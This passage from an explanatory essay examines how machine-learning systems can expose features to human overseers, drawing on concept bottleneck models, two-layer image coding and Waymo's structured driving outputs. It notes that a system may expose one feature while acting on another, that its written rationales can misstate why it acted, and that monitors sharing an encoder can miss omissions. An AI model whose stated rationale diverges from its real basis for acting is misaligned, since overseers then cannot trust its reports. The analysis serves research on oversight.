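Suppose that, whenever the delivery robot's path is blocked, the added label is either "person" or "box". The "clear / blocked" code leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about this label when the path is blocked, which happens in half of all scenes, so L₁ is at least 0.5 bits on average. With the "clear / box / person" code, L₁ can be 0. Both codes allow perfect braking, so the lowest total loss is 0.5λ₁ for the first and 0 for the second. The second code therefore has the lower minimum loss for any positive λ₁.

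If the training loss also includes a penalty of β for each bit in the code, the three-way code adds 0.5β to the loss and subtracts 0.5λ₁. Training then restores the distinction only if λ₁ is greater than β. A designer who adds the label but gives it too little weight could end up with the same two-way code as before.

Training on additional targets can also improve performance on the original task. *Foundation4D* (Zhou, 2026) describes a model that estimates a car's surroundings from several cameras. Its outputs include the positions of objects, the shape of the scene and which parts of the space are occupied. Training on all of these together raised the object detection score by 1.2 points over training on detection alone. Adding detection to the training on geometry also reduced one kind of position error by 13.4 per cent. In this case, making the model's outputs more informative for an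 overseer did not reduce accuracy, though people or programs still had to produce the labels.

The cartoon robots are a counterexample, showing that a badly chosen training target can remove useful information from an encoding. One of the models that Skirzyński and colleagues tested used a single encoding of the picture both to detect concepts and to predict the type. When they removed the concept losses from its training, it became 8 points more accurate. This model had the incomplete concept list, and they conclude that learning incomplete concepts had made the encoding less informative about the type.

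Designers who don't want to choose features can train the system to reconstruct its whole input. This needs no labels, but it weights every pixel equally. A hazard that covers 4 by 4 pixels of a 64-by-64 image makes up 0.4 per cent of it, so an encoder can omit the hazard and still reconstruct nearly everything else. The reconstructed image can also mislead a person who inspects it. In their survey of world-model safety, Wang and colleagues point out that predicted images are easy to inspect, but realistic ones can conceal physical errors.

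No added target can supply what the sensors never recorded, such as the temperature of the wax in colour images.

### One layer for machines and another for people

Another option is to let the machine have a compact code and keep a second record for people. Engineers already do this with images from traffic cameras, which recognition software analyses all the time but people view only occasionally. Tatsumi, Zeng and Watanabe (2025), in *Explicit Residual-Based Scalable Image Coding for Humans and Machines*, describe a system with two layers:

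1. A base layer compresses the image for recognition software. It keeps the boundaries of objects and discards textures and most facial details.
2. The system decodes this layer into a rough image and subtracts it from the original, pixel by pixel.
3. An added layer compresses the difference.
4. When a person wants to look, the system adds the decoded difference back to the rough image.

The difference in step 2 records exactly what the machine's version left out. An investigator could compare the two images to see whether the one the software received was missing a detail.

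Adding the second layer takes more bits and computation, but it doesn't affect recognition because the base layer stays fixed. For the same image quality, this method needed up to 29.57 per cent fewer bits than an earlier two-layer system. A variant that subtracts internal features instead of pixels saved only 2 to 8 per cent, but its encoder needs less computation.

When space is limited, giving more to one layer leaves less for the others. In *Training-Free Continuous Bitrate Control for Scalable Image Coding for Humans and Machines*, Tatsumi and Watanabe (2026) shrank the base layer in steps and measured how well standard programs could still find objects.

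| Base layer, bits per pixel | Detection, YOLOv5 | Detection, Mask R-CNN | Outlining objects, Mask R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.227 | 41.9 | 35.6 | 32.1 |
| 0.143 | 39.5 | 32.5 | 29.2 |
| 0.103 | 35.6 | 28.5 | 25.5 |
| 0.069 | 29.0 | 21.8 | 19.1 |

Cutting the bits by 37 per cent, from 0.227 to 0.143, lowered the first detection score by 2.4 points, but cutting them by 70 per cent lowered it by 12.9. A smaller base layer could give people better images for the same total number of bits, so the best division of bits between the layers depends on whether recognition or viewing matters more. People can examine the added layer after an accident only if someone stored it beforehand.

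### Objects and road layouts in driving systems

Self-driving cars can keep this kind of record as objects and maps. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes the model behind the company's driverless taxis. Its components exchange embeddings, which are learned vectors, and can all be trained together. The model also produces compact structured outputs, including objects, their attributes and elements of the road layout.

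Slides by Tsui (2026), *ML at Waymo*, describe three components. One combines camera, lidar and radar data and outputs both objects and embeddings. Another, a vision-language model, outputs scene descriptions, written rationales and its own embeddings. A third produces the driving actions and predicts what other road users will do.

Waymo presents this partly as a safety measure. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Srikanth Thirumalai, who heads Waymo's onboard software, says competitors' growing reliance on single end-to-end systems introduces risks, because even the best models still hallucinate. Tsui's slides report 82 to 92 per cent fewer crashes than average human drivers in three categories of crash, including those that cause injuries, over more than 170 million miles. These are the company's own figures, and they cover the whole system, including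 its sensors and maps, so they can't show how much the readable outputs contributed.

Those outputs may also be less readable than the word "object" suggests. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, an outside account, says that Waymo's model separates a scene into objects but learns how to represent each one. According to the article, each object probably gets a learned vector, as in a 2024 Waymo paper, instead of a list of attributes chosen by a programmer. If so, an overseer could count the objects near the car but would still need a probe to learn what the system has recorded about them.

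The list can also omit what the driving system misses. Wang and colleagues note that models organised around objects may miss rare or hidden ones, and that components with a shared representation can fail together. If the encoder leaves out a pedestrian, the list and the plan probably will too, and a monitor that compares the two will find that they agree. A monitor with its own encoder or sensor is more likely to detect the omission. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) puts sensors first and argues that cameras alone are not enough.

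### General-purpose encoders

Every design so far except full reconstruction requires someone to choose what to expose. A designer could instead use an encoder that was not trained for the task, which may keep features that training on the task would discard.

In Sevetlidis's experiment with photographs of plants and animals, further training on biological families made the general-purpose network better at identifying families but worse at identifying species. Without this training, the network would have kept much of the information about species but been moderately worse at identifying families. Large pre-trained encoders also make planning much slower than LeWorldModel's compact encoder does.

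The base layer in the image-coding system is a second example, since it was not trained for any particular recognition task. The same layer worked with two different detection programs and for outlining objects, whereas earlier designs needed separate training for each task. But it still discards textures and faces, so an overseer might not be able to tell whether there was ice on the road or whether a pedestrian was looking towards the car. Its developers count the loss of facial detail as a benefit for privacy.

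Even an encoder trained for no specific task has a training objective, so an overseer has to test it for the features they need. These tests will probably require more labels than reading a concept score, because the features in a general-purpose representation aren't named.

### Overseers need compression too

Exposing more information isn't always helpful, because a person can take in only so much. *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI* (Sanneman, Tucker and Shah, 2023) studied this limit directly. Earlier work had found that people coped well with explanations in which related features were grouped by hand, and the 2023 study used the information bottleneck to generate the groups automatically.

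In one experiment, 51 people learned which squares of a 5-by-5 grid were worth visiting. Each explanation was a heat map that divided the squares into one to eight groups, and more groups conveyed more bits. The researchers also made maps that grouped the squares for a different purpose, such as predicting which column a square was in. These maps could carry as many bits but were less accurate about the squares' values, so the researchers could vary the amount of information separately from its relevance.

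After viewing a map, participants ranked features by importance, drew the best path they could find and rated their mental workload. On a grid with random values, the less accurate the map was about value, the worse the rankings (rank correlation −0.83) and the paths (−0.68). Workload rose with the number of bits (0.53). On a grid where values changed gradually, inaccuracy was linked even more strongly to worse rankings (−0.97), but the link between bits and workload was weak and not statistically significant (0.23).

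A second experiment, with 47 people, used the values of colours. Workload again rose with the number of bits, though the increase was significant only when the researchers pooled the data and allowed for differences between participants. The accuracy of the maps affected the rankings but had no clear effect on the paths. Sanneman and colleagues suggest that this was partly because people had to apply what they learned from the colour map to a separate grid.

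These were small puzzles with known answers, very different from supervising a robot, but they support the practical point that the same number of bits can be useful or useless depending on what they describe. The delivery robot and the safety officer need different compressed codes. "Clear / blocked" is enough for braking, and "person / no person" is enough to answer the officer's question.

### Whether the exposed feature drives the action

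With any of the four designs, a system may expose one feature and act on another. This is explicit in the two-layer image system, where the recognition software never uses the added layer. A driving system could list a cyclist correctly while its steering depended on something in the embeddings, and its written rationale could likewise misstate why it steered as it did. Training a robot to label people doesn't make it treat them differently from boxes.

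A strict concept bottleneck model scores a fixed list of named concepts and bases its decision only on those scores, so nothing outside the listed concepts should affect the decision. This no longer holds if the scores leak, meaning that they also carry information about something other than the concepts they are named for. The model can also lose a lot of accuracy if the list leaves out concepts that the task requires.

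For the other designs, engineers can test the connection. They can delete the cyclist from the object list, leave everything else alone and see whether the planned path changes. If it doesn't, the list may still be accurate, but it doesn't explain why the car steers as it does. The erasure methods used with probes test the same thing inside a latent state. Designers can also train for the connection, as Espinosa Zarlenga did by giving the model corrected concepts during training. In one test, the loss used for this made an ordinary network respond to corrections even though it was never trained to predict the concepts.

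These tests show that a feature has an effect, but they don't show that it is the only feature that does. The leaky bird model responded properly to corrections of its 22 concepts, but much of its accuracy still came from unlabeled information.

### Features that nobody listed

The other objection is harder to answer, because nobody can list in advance every feature that will matter, and the failures overseers most want to catch often involve something unexpected. The missing foot shapes are a mild case because the researchers knew what was missing. In a warehouse, overseers might not learn that a feature was missing until there was an accident.

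However, if a model with fully corrected concepts is still much less accurate on one group of cases than on others, as with the cartoon robots (77 and 92 per cent), the list of concepts probably lacks something those cases share. This check works only when someone has the right answers and enough cases of the relevant kind. It can't detect the absence of a feature that affects safety but not the measured task, such as the difference between a person and a box.

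A second approach is to preserve more than the listed features. Reconstruction, general-purpose encoders and the added image layer all keep details that nobody specified, so an investigator can look for a feature after learning that it matters. In the foot-shape example, one of the models that Skirzyński and colleagues tested gave each concept a whole vector instead of a single score, which let extra information through. A probe trained on robots with the unfamiliar feet could tell whether the feet were pointy or flat 99 per cent of the time, but a probe trained only on the familiar feet was right between 30 and 90 per cent of the time on the unfamiliar ones. The model had kept the information, but not in a form that it could use properly or that an existing monitor could read reliably. To recover it reliably, someone first had to notice the new kind of foot and label examples of it.
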